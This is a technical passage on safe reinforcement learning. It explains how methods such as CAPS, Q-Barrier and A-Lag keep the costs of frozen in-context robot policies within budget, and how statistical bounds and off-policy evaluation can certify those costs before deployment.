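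This weakens the earlier case against imitation, since SCARED's clear lead was over the older version. No one has compared SCARED directly with the newer version. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED out because it learns by acting in the training environments, while Safe AD learns from fixed recordings.

A drawback of the teacher is that someone has to design a search strategy, an expert and a signal for switching between them for each environment. This is easy on a grid, but a developer who could write a good search strategy for every new kind of task would have less need for a learned one.

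### A new budget on a familiar task

Sometimes the task stays the same and only the budget changes, as when a crop-spraying drone covers the same field with a smaller battery. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues) presents CAPS, a method for this case that switches among several fixed policies. Two policies are enough, both trained on recorded data, one only to maximize reward and the other only to keep cost low.

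At each step, each policy proposes an action. CAPS adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost of each proposal and discards any whose total exceeds the budget. Among the rest, it takes the action with the highest predicted return. Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 3. If the robot's fast action has a predicted future cost of 2.5 and the careful one 1, CAPS takes the careful one. With a budget of 6, it could take the fast one, and neither policy would need retraining. If no proposal fits the budget, CAPS takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

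The prediction assumes that the robot follows the low-cost policy from the next step on, so there is always a way to retreat. If the cost predictions are perfect, the expected cost of an episode with $T$ steps is at most

$$\max(V_c,\, \delta) + T\varepsilon ,$$

where $V_c$ is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The term $\varepsilon$ measures luck. It is the largest difference that chance can make, in a single step, to the lowest achievable future cost. On a known grid where moves always succeed, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the policy stays within any achievable budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 30 steps, the bound allows an overspend of 3.

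The theorem doesn't help on an unfamiliar layout, where the robot has no accurate cost predictions to filter with. Even on familiar tasks, accurate predictions are hard to get from recordings. When Chemingui and colleagues estimated each policy's future cost separately, the estimates exceeded the limit so often that CAPS kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward.

Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 simulated tasks, each with three cost limits. When costs were averaged over the limits, the better of two versions stayed within budget on 34 tasks, compared with 19 for the constrained decision transformer, a single network that takes the budget as an input. Averaging over the limits again makes the result look better than it is. At the tightest of the three limits, 10 or 20 depending on the task, CAPS stayed within budget on 28 tasks. When the researchers halved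 those limits but kept the same tasks, it stayed within budget on 18.

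## Can a layer around the frozen parameters keep cost within budget?

CAPS filters the actions of fixed policies by their predicted cost. On an unfamiliar task, those predictions have to come from the context. Q-Barrier and A-Lag are methods for controlling the cost of a frozen in-context policy on such tasks. Before each step, Q-Barrier forecasts the cost of the rest of the episode. A-Lag adjusts a penalty on cost after each episode, based on that episode's actual cost.

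### Comparing forecasts with the remaining budget

Kwon and colleagues built Q-Barrier on SCARED. An encoder condenses the context and the current state into a short vector $Z$, called the latent state. Four networks, the *cost critics*, read $Z$ and a possible action $A$, and each forecasts the total cost from this step to the end of the episode. Q-Barrier takes the highest of the four forecasts, $Q^+(Z,A)$, and subtracts it from the remaining budget $B$ to get the action's *margin*:

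$$b(A) = B - Q^+(Z,A).$$

It then reweights the probabilities of the frozen policy,

$$w(A) = \pi_\theta(A)\, e^{-\max(-b(A),\,0)},$$

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An action that fits the remaining budget keeps its full weight. If the forecast exceeds the budget by $x$, the weight shrinks by a factor of $e^x$.

Suppose a robot on the dark grid has a remaining budget of 2:

| Move | Frozen policy | Four forecasts | Margin | After reweighting |
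|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 4.0 | −2 | 13% |
| East | 30% | 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 | 0.5 | 59% |
| South | 10% | 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 | 0 | 20% |
| West | 10% | 1.4, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 | −1 | 7% |

One critic's forecast for north is within the remaining budget, but the highest forecast is twice that budget, so north drops from the most likely move to the third most likely. The robot may still go north. A hard version of the shield would remove north and west, and if no move fit the budget, it would choose the one with the lowest forecast. The two versions performed similarly in most tests. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft one because a small forecasting error near the threshold can't switch an action from allowed to forbidden.

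For robots with continuous actions, Q-Barrier samples eight actions from the frozen policy and reweights only those, so it can't find a safe action that the policy never proposes.

The program is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25, or by 1.5 in the navigation tasks, before the comparison. In the example, this raises the threshold to 2.5 and the probability of going north to about 20%. The critics also use rescaled units of cost, and Kwon and colleagues don't state the scale, although it determines how strongly the shield discourages each predicted collision.

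### A bound on the margin

The accompanying theorem limits how much margin the robot can lose in one step. Let $V(Z)$ be the lowest forecast $Q^+(Z,A)$ among the available actions, so that $B - V(Z)$ is the best margin in the current state. The robot takes action $A$, pays a cost $C$ and reaches a new latent state $Z'$. A learned model had predicted the latent state $\hat Z$ instead. The best margin in the new state is

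$$B - C - V(Z') = \underbrace{B - Q^+(Z,A)}_{b(A)} + \big[Q^+(Z,A) - C - V(\hat Z)\big] + \big[V(\hat Z) - V(Z')\big],$$

because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is negative if the critic's forecast was too low for the cost just paid plus the forecast for what follows. Call that shortfall $e_{\text{critic}}$, counted as zero when there is none. The second bracket comes from predicting the wrong latent state. If the prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the forecasts change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it is at least $-L\varepsilon$. Therefore

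$$B - C - V(Z') \;\ge\; b(A) - e_{\text{critic}} - L\varepsilon .$$

In the example, the robot goes east with a margin of 0.5 and hits an obstacle, which leaves it a budget of 1. If the lowest forecast in the new cell is 0.9, its margin falls to 0.1. The critic had forecast a cost of 1.5, but the estimate is now $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. The margin fell by 0.4, the difference between the two estimates.

Q-Barrier never uses the latent prediction to choose an action. The prediction model helps train the encoder, and it appears in the bound only because the theorem measures the critic's shortfall at the predicted state. If the theorem measured the shortfall at the state the robot actually reached, the term $L\varepsilon$ would disappear.

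To get from one step to a whole episode, Kwon and colleagues add the *selection gap* $e_{\text{select}} = Q^+(Z,A) - V(Z)$, the amount by which the chosen action's forecast exceeds the lowest one. Adding up the one-step bounds over $T$ steps gives

$$G_c - \delta \;\le\; -\big(\delta - V(Z_0)\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(e_{\text{select},t} + e_{\text{critic},t} + L\varepsilon\big).$$

The budget $\delta$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

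$$G_c \;\le\; V(Z_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(e_{\text{select},t} + e_{\text{critic},t} + L\varepsilon\big).$$

An episode's cost is therefore at most the lowest forecast at its start plus the sum of the errors during the episode. This holds for any way of choosing among the available actions, with or without a shield. The shield directly reduces the selection gap. A policy with no gap would always take the action with the lowest forecast, regardless of reward.

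### Multiplying out the errors

Kwon and colleagues measured quantities close to the critic error and the latent error on test tasks. The table shows the sum of the two per-step averages, multiplied by the number of steps in an episode. The latent error term in this sum is the measured change in the forecast, which $L\varepsilon$ is meant to bound.

| Environment | Critic error per step | Latent error per step | Steps | Total | Budgets tested |
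|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grid | 67.2 | 0.360 | 30 | 2,026 | 1 to 15 |
| Point | 0.248 | 0.085 | 75 | 25 | 10 to 50 |
| Car | 0.104 | 0.097 | 75 | 15 | 10 to 50 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.386 | 0.043 | 200 | 86 | 0 to 5 |
| Ant | 0.719 | 0.051 | 200 | 154 | 0 to 5 |

Car has the smallest total. With a budget of 10 and an initial forecast that just meets it, the bound would allow a cost of 25 plus the selection gaps, whose sizes are unpublished. The measured cost on Car averaged about 2.4 after the first episode. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the errors alone are many times the largest budget.

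These totals are a rough guide. The published errors are in the critics' rescaled units, so comparing them with a budget would require dividing them by the unknown scale. The critic error also includes a slight discount that the theorem doesn't have. A larger scale would tighten the bound, but on the grid it would have to exceed 72 for the bound to exclude anything. No episode there can cost more than 30, so with a budget of 2 the total would have to fall below 28. At that scale, a single predicted collision over budget would reduce an action's weight by a factor of $e^{72}$, and the soft shield would behave like the hard one.

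The critics also often fail the one-step check. Q-Barrier uses the highest of their four forecasts, but even that was too low in 10% to 30% of steps, depending on the environment. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify closed-loop safety, the safety of the policy and shield running together, so the case for Q-Barrier rests on its test results.

### More return for less cost, with one exception

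Kwon and colleagues ran Q-Barrier and plain SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment, with budgets spread over the ranges in the table above. The changes below are relative to SCARED and averaged over all budgets.

| Environment | Return | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dark grid | +54% | −44% |
| Point | +36% | −2% |
| Car | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

On the grid, the Q-Barrier shield made much better use of small budgets than SCARED did. With a budget near 1, Q-Barrier reached the goal in more than 40 of 50 episodes while staying within budget on average, whereas SCARED reached it in fewer than 10. The average cost exceeded the budget mainly when the budget was close to zero.

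Kwon and colleagues also report cost reductions of 25% for Point, counted from the third episode, and 20% for Car, counted from the second. These figures leave out the earlier episodes, in which Q-Barrier incurred more cost than SCARED. The average constraint covers the whole run, over which the reduction almost disappears.

The HalfCheetah result is harder to explain. Mean cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35 and return from 253 to 154, although the budgets averaged 2.5, so the robot lost a lot of return for savings that most budgets didn't require. Kwon and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah has the largest error in predicting the latent state. But that error changed the cost forecasts by only 0.043 per step, the smallest change among the five environments, and they call the change in cost forecasts their primary measure.

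In about 20% of HalfCheetah decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the shield even though the robot still had budget left, and sampling 16 actions instead of one barely helped. On Ant, with the same budgets, the figure was under 3%. Since HalfCheetah's real costs were so low, the critics were probably overestimating the cost of almost every action the robot could take.

Q-Barrier is also only partly separate from the policy. Its encoder and critics train together with the policy, and on the grid the shield is already active while the policy collects its training data. On the grid, SCARED earned a return of 0.63 at a cost of 1.66. A version of Q-Barrier with the extra training but no shield earned a return of 0.81 at a cost of 2.00, and the full method earned 0.90 at a cost of 0.92. The extra training therefore accounts for much of the higher return, and the shield for the lower cost.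 A developer who already has a frozen policy can't assume that critics added afterwards would work as well.

The improvement also depends on the length of the run. Kwon and colleagues trained the networks for Point and Car with a context of 1,500 steps, about 20 episodes. When they ran the networks for 100 episodes, with only the latest 1,500 steps as context, performance became much worse. On Point, the mean cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, and the success rate halved. On Car, the success rate fell from 91% to 4% by episode 50. One possible reason is that the context in training always included the start of the run, when the robot was still searching, but after episode 20 the context no longer includes it.

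### A-Lag changes one number after each episode

Q-Barrier can't correct a critic that makes the same mistake in every episode, except through what the frozen networks infer from the context. A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian) responds to the overspending itself. Kwon and colleagues designed it for Safe AD, the network that imitates recorded learning histories. They add a small output layer that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(A)$ of each action. Training this layer doesn't alter the policy, so A-Lag, unlike Q-Barrier, is an addition to an existing network.

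During episode $k$, the robot draws its actions from

$$\pi_{\lambda_k}(A) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(A)\, e^{-\lambda_k \hat c(A)} .$$

The multiplier starts at $\lambda_1 = 0$, which leaves the frozen policy unchanged. After each episode, A-Lag compares the realised cost with the budget:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\!\left(\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}},\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\right).$$

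Here $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in training, and "clip" sets negative values to zero and values above $\lambda_{\max}$ to $\lambda_{\max}$. On the grid, $B_{\max} = 15$ and $\eta = \lambda_{\max} = 1$. With a budget of 3, a first episode that costs 9 raises the multiplier to $6/15 = 0.4$, and a second episode that costs 1.5 lowers it to 0.3.

A higher multiplier never raises the average predicted cost of the next action. To see this, let $Z_\lambda$ be the sum of all the weights $\pi_\theta(A)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(A)}$. The first derivative of $\ln Z_\lambda$ is minus the mean predicted cost, and the second derivative is the variance of the predicted cost, so

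$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c\,] = -\text{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c\,) \le 0 .$$

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 2, the mean is 1. A multiplier of 0.4 lowers the probability of the costly action to 31% and the mean to 0.62. If both actions have the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and the multiplier has no effect. This may happen when a robot is surrounded by unexplored cells, because it has no reason to expect more cost in one direction than in another.

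The result holds only for a fixed context and for the predicted cost of a single step. A move with a low predicted cost may lead into a corner full of obstacles, and the choice of move changes the context that follows. Kwon and colleagues note both limits, and their trials with constant multipliers on training tasks confirm that they matter. On Point and Car, a larger multiplier sometimes led to *more* episodes over budget.

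### The average overspend, as long as the cap is never reached

The update rule implies a bound on the average cost that Kwon and colleagues don't state. Suppose the cap never cuts the multiplier off during a run. Clipping at zero can only make the new value higher. With $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_{K+1} \le \lambda_{\max}$, adding up the updates, as for the multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, therefore gives

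$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_c(\tau_k) - \delta \;\le\; \frac{B_{\max}\,\lambda_{\max}}{\eta K} .$$

Kwon and colleagues set $\eta = \lambda_{\max}$ in every environment, so the right-hand side is $B_{\max}/K$. This is 0.3 on the grid, 2.5 in the navigation tasks and 1.5 in the velocity tasks, compared with average budgets of 8, 30 and 7.5. The bound applies to the realised costs of every run, whether or not the predicted costs are accurate. It looks far better than the bound for Q-Barrier.

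The difficulty lies in the condition about the cap, however. Without a cap, the inequality with $\lambda_{K+1}$ in place of $\lambda_{\max}$ would hold even for a robot that did not respond to its multiplier, but the multiplier and the bound would grow forever. A finite bound is useful only if a high multiplier brings the cost down to the budget, which depends on the policy and the task. If a robot on the grid exceeds the budget by 8 in every episode, its multiplier reaches the cap after two episodes. The multiplier then stops rising, although the robot still exceeds the budget by 8 per episode.

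Kwon and colleagues chose the cap to protect the return, which does not ensure that the policy is safe at the cap. They tried constant multipliers on training tasks and took the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of its original level.

The multiplier's reported peak was between 25% and 46% of the cap, but this is an average over many runs on training tasks, and single runs may have gone much higher. On Ant, an episode that breaks the budget exceeds it by about 12 on average. One such episode raises the multiplier by $12/15$, or 80% of the cap, so two in close succession are enough to reach the cap.

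### Assuming that a safe setting exists

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, prove a bound of the same form and state the missing condition openly. Their method adjusts a number $a_t$ that makes decisions more aggressive as it rises, so it plays the part of $-\lambda$. After each decision, the program observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t),$$

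where $\varepsilon$ is the average loss that the user accepts. The theorem assumes that the decisions are *eventually safe*. This means that there is a setting $a_{\text{safe}}$ such that, whenever $a$ stays at or below it for $m$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens in the world. If $a_1$ is no more than one step $\eta$ below $a_{\text{safe}}$, then for every $t \ge m$

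$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_s \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{(a_1 - a_{\text{safe}})/\eta + m}{t} .$$

The proof adds up the updates as above and then shows that $a$ has a lower bound. Each step lowers $a$ by at most $\eta$. After $m$ steps in the safe range, the average loss over those steps is at most $\varepsilon$, so $a$ is no lower than it was $m$ steps earlier. Therefore $a$ never drops below $a_{\text{safe}} - m\eta$.

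The guarantee from Lekeufack and colleagues holds even if the data come from an adversary, but it assumes that a safe setting exists. That is an assumption about the world, although they advertise the guarantee as free of any assumptions on the world model. They acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that users need knowledge of their field to find one. In one of their simulations, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and fails more often as the belt speeds up, so slowing the belt is obviously safe. But no value of $\lambda$ is known to be safe for a robot on a grid it has never seen.

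Even with a safe setting, A-Lag could exceed the budget because its multiplier is capped at 1. In an extreme case on the grid with a budget of 2, the robot stands still on a clear cell at no cost when the multiplier is at least 0.5, and spends all 30 steps on an obstacle when it is lower. The first episode costs 30 and would raise the multiplier to 1.87, but the cap limits it to 1. Each zero-cost episode then lowers it by 0.13, so it falls below 0.5 after four of them and the next episode costs 30 again. The average cost is 6, three times the budget. Without the cap, there would be many more zero-cost episodes between the costly ones, and the average over 50 episodes would be 2.4, which matches the accounting.

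*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to supply a reference policy that they already know is safe. Data from that policy determine how far an untested policy may depart from it, and the resulting limit on risk holds from the start of deployment. The safe policy has the same role here as in the algorithms that keep learning.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a learned forecast of safety to decide when to override the task policy, and adjusts the threshold for overriding with an update like the one above. In the long run, the method limits how often the forecast falls below its threshold while the task policy is in control. The guarantee therefore applies to the forecast, which only approximates real safety.

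A bound on an average can also fail to prevent the harm the user cares about. Lekeufack and colleagues had a simulated robot cross a recorded scene full of pedestrians and required it to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. With a slow update, the robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. With faster updates, it avoided collisions and reached its goal in about 17 seconds, whereas the most cautious planner never arrived. These results come from a single scene.

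### When mean cost, violation rate and excess cost disagree

Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with Safe AD, using three training runs of each. They also ran the A-Lag network with its multiplier $\lambda$ held at zero. This version trains its policy exactly as Safe AD does, so any difference between the two comes from chance in training. Each cell gives the results for Safe AD, A-Lag at $\lambda = 0$ and the full A-Lag, in that order.

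| Environment | Final return | Mean episode cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grid | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.83 | 3.85 / 3.64 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 20.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.39 |
| Point | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 10.0 / 10.2 / 9.7 | 13.9% / 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 4.24 / 3.88 |
| Car | 0.49 / 0.51 / 0.46 | 14.8 / 14.3 / 11.8 | 20.7% / 20.1% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 5.72 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 207 / 221 / 219 | 3.70 / 3.89 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 18.2% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 2.20 / 1.99 |
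| Ant | 351 / 289 / 286 | 5.55 / 3.54 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 21.0% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 1.56 / 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower return in four. It never had both a higher return and less frequent budget violations in the same environment. The benefit was clearest in Car, where the multiplier cut the mean cost by 17% and the excess cost by 30%, but lowered the success rate by 4.5 points.

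On Ant, the comparison with Safe AD is misleading. The mean cost fell from 5.55 to 3.54 with the multiplier at zero, so chance in training produced the whole reduction. Switching the multiplier on raised the mean cost to 4.08, and most of that increase came from one of the three training runs.

Ant is also where the other two measures part ways. A-Lag broke the budget about half as often as Safe AD, yet their excess costs are almost equal. The excess cost is the violation rate times the average size of an overspend,

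$$\mathbb{E}[\max(G_c - \delta,\, 0)] = P(G_c > \delta)\;\mathbb{E}[\,G_c - \delta \mid G_c > \delta\,],$$

and dividing one by the other gives an average overspend of 6 for Safe AD and 12 for A-Lag. The multiplier made overspending rarer and larger. If every breach of the budget stops the robot for an inspection, A-Lag is much the better choice on Ant. If cost stands for wear beyond a tolerable level, it gains nothing.

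HalfCheetah shows the opposite pattern. A-Lag's mean cost is slightly lower than Safe AD's, but it exceeds the budget more often, though by less each time (about 13 instead of 20). Mean cost alone would show a small improvement and hide the extra breaches. Earlier work on safe in-context learning, including the tests of Q-Barrier, judged budgets by episode cost and did not report how often or by how much they were exceeded, so it is unclear whether Q-Barrier's lower cost also comes with more frequent breaches.

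How much the adjustment during deployment contributes is also uncertain. Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag with a constant multiplier chosen on training tasks. On the grid, the two performed almost identically, with returns of 0.83 and mean costs of 3.45 and 3.47. The adaptive multiplier had a lower cost on Car (11.8 against 13.3) but a higher cost on Ant (4.1 against 3.5). The two also differ in the average size of the penalty, so even the gap on Car may not come from adaptation. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that, for frozen driving policies, well-chosen fixed safety margins remained competitive with margins that adapt online.

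The training data also affect A-Lag's cost. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of strong experts in the recordings, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in only 16 of 25 combinations. On Ant, with recordings of weak experts only, A-Lag's mean cost was 19, three times that of Safe AD.

### Is a policy with a moving multiplier still fixed?

The policy is fixed by the definition used here, since a fixed formula computes the multiplier $\lambda$ from the history. If $\lambda$ counts as part of the state, as it does for Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ never changes.

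This view doesn't make it any easier to guarantee that costs stay within the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) objects that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that some policy of this kind satisfies the constraint with certainty, but that it is unclear whether their algorithm trains one. The gap between proving that such a policy exists and training one is wider for A-Lag, because its network is trained without $\lambda$ and the reweighting is applied from outside.

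Tests must also account for the moving multiplier. It resets to zero when a run begins, so episodes within a run have different distributions, and testing only first episodes reveals little about the tenth. On the grid, $\lambda$ can also retain the effect of exceeding the budget for much longer than Safe AD's short context does, so restoring the network and its context without the multiplier would mean testing a different policy.

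If an operator keeps the multiplier from one run to the next, tests that started at $\lambda = 0$ no longer describe the system, just as old tests no longer describe an agent that keeps its parameter updates. An operator may still want to keep it, because a robot that starts at zero has no protection in its first episode. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* recommends something like this for a series of tasks that share the same source of uncertainty, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones.

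## What can testing prove about a frozen policy before it is deployed?

A developer tests the same policy that will run in deployment, as long as the operator starts every deployment run with the tested parameters, an empty context and any Lagrange multiplier at its initial value. The test runs on a task are then a random sample of the runs that users will get on that task, so statistics can show how far the average cost in testing might be from the average cost in deployment.

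### From a measured mean to a bound

Let $X_i$ be the average episode cost in test run $i$, and let $\bar X_n$ be the mean of $n$ independent runs. The average constraint limits $\mu$, the expected value of each $X_i$. $\bar X_n$ may be lower than $\mu$ by chance, so the developer adds a margin $t$.

Assume that an episode costs between 0 and $b$. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{sn(\mu - \bar X_n)}$ gives

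$$P(\mu - \bar X_n \ge t) \;\le\; e^{-snt} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(\mu - X_i)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-snt}\, e^{n s^2 b^2/8} .$$

The first step needs independence to split the expectation into a product. The second is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any variable with a range of $b$. The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 4t/b^2$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen error probability $\beta$ yields *Hoeffding's bound*: with probability at least $1 - \beta$,

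$$\mu \;\le\; \bar X_n + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}} .$$

For episode costs between 0 and 50 and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Independent runs | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 |

These margins are large compared with the costs in published tests. Kwon and colleagues tested Q-Barrier, also with 100 tasks, and mean episode costs on Point and Car were between 2.4 and 4.0 after the first few episodes, with or without the shield. If an episode there could cost up to 50, the margin would be larger than the mean cost. Those means also combine budgets from 10 to 50, so a developer who wants to promise to stay within a budget of 10 would need separate runs at that budget.

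Hoeffding's bound is loose when costs are low, because it allows for the worst case in which every run costs either 0 or 50. A sharper version uses the *relative entropy* between two probabilities,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

The developer divides the measured mean by 50 to get $p$, finds the largest $q$ for which $D(p\,\|\,q) \le \ln(1/\beta)/n$, and multiplies that $q$ by 50 to get the upper bound. For a measured mean of 3 from 100 runs, the bound is 6.8 instead of 9.1.

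Even so, 10,000 runs may be impossible on a real robot, though they may be easy in simulation. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites recent work on using fewer trials to compare policies and using imperfect simulators to evaluate them.

### Why a run counts only once

A test of 100 runs with 50 episodes each contains 5,000 episodes. If each episode counted as an independent sample, $n$ would be 5,000 and the margin would be only 0.9. Counting this way is valid for a memoryless policy on a fixed task, whose episodes are independent, but not for a policy that carries context from one episode to the next.

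Suppose a developer tests a robot in 100 runs of 50 episodes each. In each run, the robot finds a route by chance in the first episode and repeats it in the rest. The route costs nothing in 90% of runs and 30 per episode in the other 10%, so the true mean is 3. In about 21% of tests, at most seven runs go badly, and the measured mean is 2.1 or less. A developer who treats the 5,000 episodes as independent would then announce with 95% confidence that the true mean is below 3. This error is about four times as frequent as the 5% that 95% confidence allows, because every episode in a run has the same cost and the test therefore provides only 100 independent measurements.

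The same applies to tasks. Ten runs on each of 100 layouts give 1,000 observations of how the policy does on those layouts, but only 100 for estimating how it will do on a new one. A bound on the mean cost over layouts also allows the cost to be high on some layouts if it is low on others.

Testing the per-episode constraint takes more data. A developer has to bound the expected cost of each of the $K$ episodes separately, and each run gives only one observation per episode. If each bound fails with probability at most $\beta/K$, all of them hold together with probability at least $1 - \beta$. For 100 runs of 50 episodes, dividing $\beta$ this way raises the margin from 6.1 to 9.3.

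### A test without violations

A developer may care less about mean cost than about how often a run goes wrong, for instance by including at least one episode that exceeds its budget. If a run goes wrong with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is below 5% once $p$ exceeds $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$. By this *rule of three*, after 100 clean runs the developer can be 95% confident that at most 3% of runs go wrong. Showing that at most one run in a thousand goes wrong takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run in 100 goes wrong, the upper limit rises from 3% to 4.7%.

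A test in which no run exceeds a chosen threshold can also give a tighter bound on the mean than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the budget is 10, a run's average episode cost cannot exceed 50, and none of 100 test runs has an average above 8. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 3% of runs exceed 8, so the mean is at most $0.97 \times 8 + 0.03 \times 50$, or about 9.3, which is within budget. The developer has to choose the threshold of 8 before looking at the results.

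### Picking the best of twenty policies

All these bounds assume that the developer fixed the policy before the test. Suppose instead that a developer tests twenty policies in 100 runs each and keeps one that had no violations. If every policy has a violation in 3% of runs, each has about a 5% chance of a clean test, and the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is 62%, even though none is better than the others.

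One remedy is to divide the error probability among the candidates. For $m$ policies, the margin becomes

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{2n}} ,$$

and all $m$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1 - \beta$. In the earlier example with 100 runs, the margin rises from 6.1 to 8.7 for twenty policies and to 11.1 for a thousand. The correction grows slowly, so a developer can afford many candidates but has to count all of them, including those that differ only in a setting such as the strength of a shield.

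The other remedy is to choose the policy on one set of runs and test only that policy on a fresh set, which brings the margin back to 6.1. But if the policy fails and the developer adjusts it and retests it on the same held-out tasks, the developer is then using those tasks to select the policy.

### Estimating cost without running the policy

Testing may itself be dangerous. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) distinguishes *statistical model checking*, which runs the policy many times, from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the policy's performance from data that another policy collected.

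The simplest off-policy method is *importance sampling*. Suppose an old policy $\pi_b$ produced episodes $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, and the developer wants the expected cost of a new policy $\pi$. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often should count for more:

$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_c(\tau_i), \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

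The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the developer doesn't need to know them. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy gives some probability to every action the new one might take. The data contain no information about the cost of an action the old policy never tried.

Even with full coverage, the weights can become enormous. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.9 where the old one took it with probability 0.8, the ratio for that step is 1.125. The weight is the product of these ratios, so it can reach 34 over 30 steps. Hoeffding's margin grows in the same proportion because it depends on the largest possible value of $w_i\,G_c(\tau_i)$. For a policy that carries context, the product covers the whole deployment run, and over 1,500 steps the weight can exceed $10^{76}$. Importance sampling is therefore practical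 for short episodes and small policy changes, but hardly for a long in-context run.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general framework for specifying and regulating undesirable behaviour in learning algorithms. Berducci and Grosu build on this framework and define safety as a property of the algorithm: with high probability, it does not return a policy that performs below a given threshold.

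The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes such a safety test for several candidate policies. The test uses a modified form of importance sampling to estimate each candidate's performance, then computes a lower confidence bound for each candidate and an upper confidence bound for a baseline. A candidate passes if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound on every measure of safety. With $l$ candidates, each bound gets a share $1/(l+1)$ of the permitted error, so that all the bounds hold together with the required confidence. If the measure is the negative of cost, a candidate passes only if the data show that its cost is lower than the baseline's.

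The preprint computes these bounds with Student's *t*-test, which uses the observed spread of the data instead of the largest possible cost. This usually gives a much smaller margin. If the average cost per run has a standard deviation of 5 across 100 runs, the margin is 0.8 instead of 6.1. But the *t*-test is only approximate, and it can fail when large costs are rare. If a policy costs 50 per episode in 2% of runs and nothing otherwise, about 13% of 100-run tests will contain no costly run. In those tests the observed mean and spread are both zero, so the upper bound on mean cost is also zero, although the true mean is 1.

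Le and colleagues avoid long products of weights. Their *fitted Q evaluation* trains a network to predict the future cost $Q(s,a)$ of each action under the new policy. In each round, the target for a recorded step is the cost of that step plus the discounted prediction from the previous round for the action that the new policy would take next:

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_{\text{old}}\big(s', \pi(s')\big) .$$

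In tests on the racing game with image input, this method estimated cost much more accurately than the importance-sampling methods it was compared with. On the frozen lake, it was about as good as the best of them.

The accompanying error bound shows how much the method depends on the data. Apart from a term that vanishes with more rounds, it multiplies the error of the network's fit by

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma\,\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}} ,$$

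where the *concentration coefficient* $\kappa$ measures how much more often a policy could visit some situation than the recordings do. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and perfect coverage ($\kappa = 1$), the factor is already about 1,000. Le and colleagues mention a combination lock as a case where $\kappa$ can grow without limit. Only one sequence of actions opens such a lock, so random data almost never include what happens afterwards, and the method needs exponentially many samples.

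### Training and certifying on the same environments

A held-out test requires setting aside environments that the developer could have trained on. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) use the same environments for training and testing, and correct for the reuse. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".

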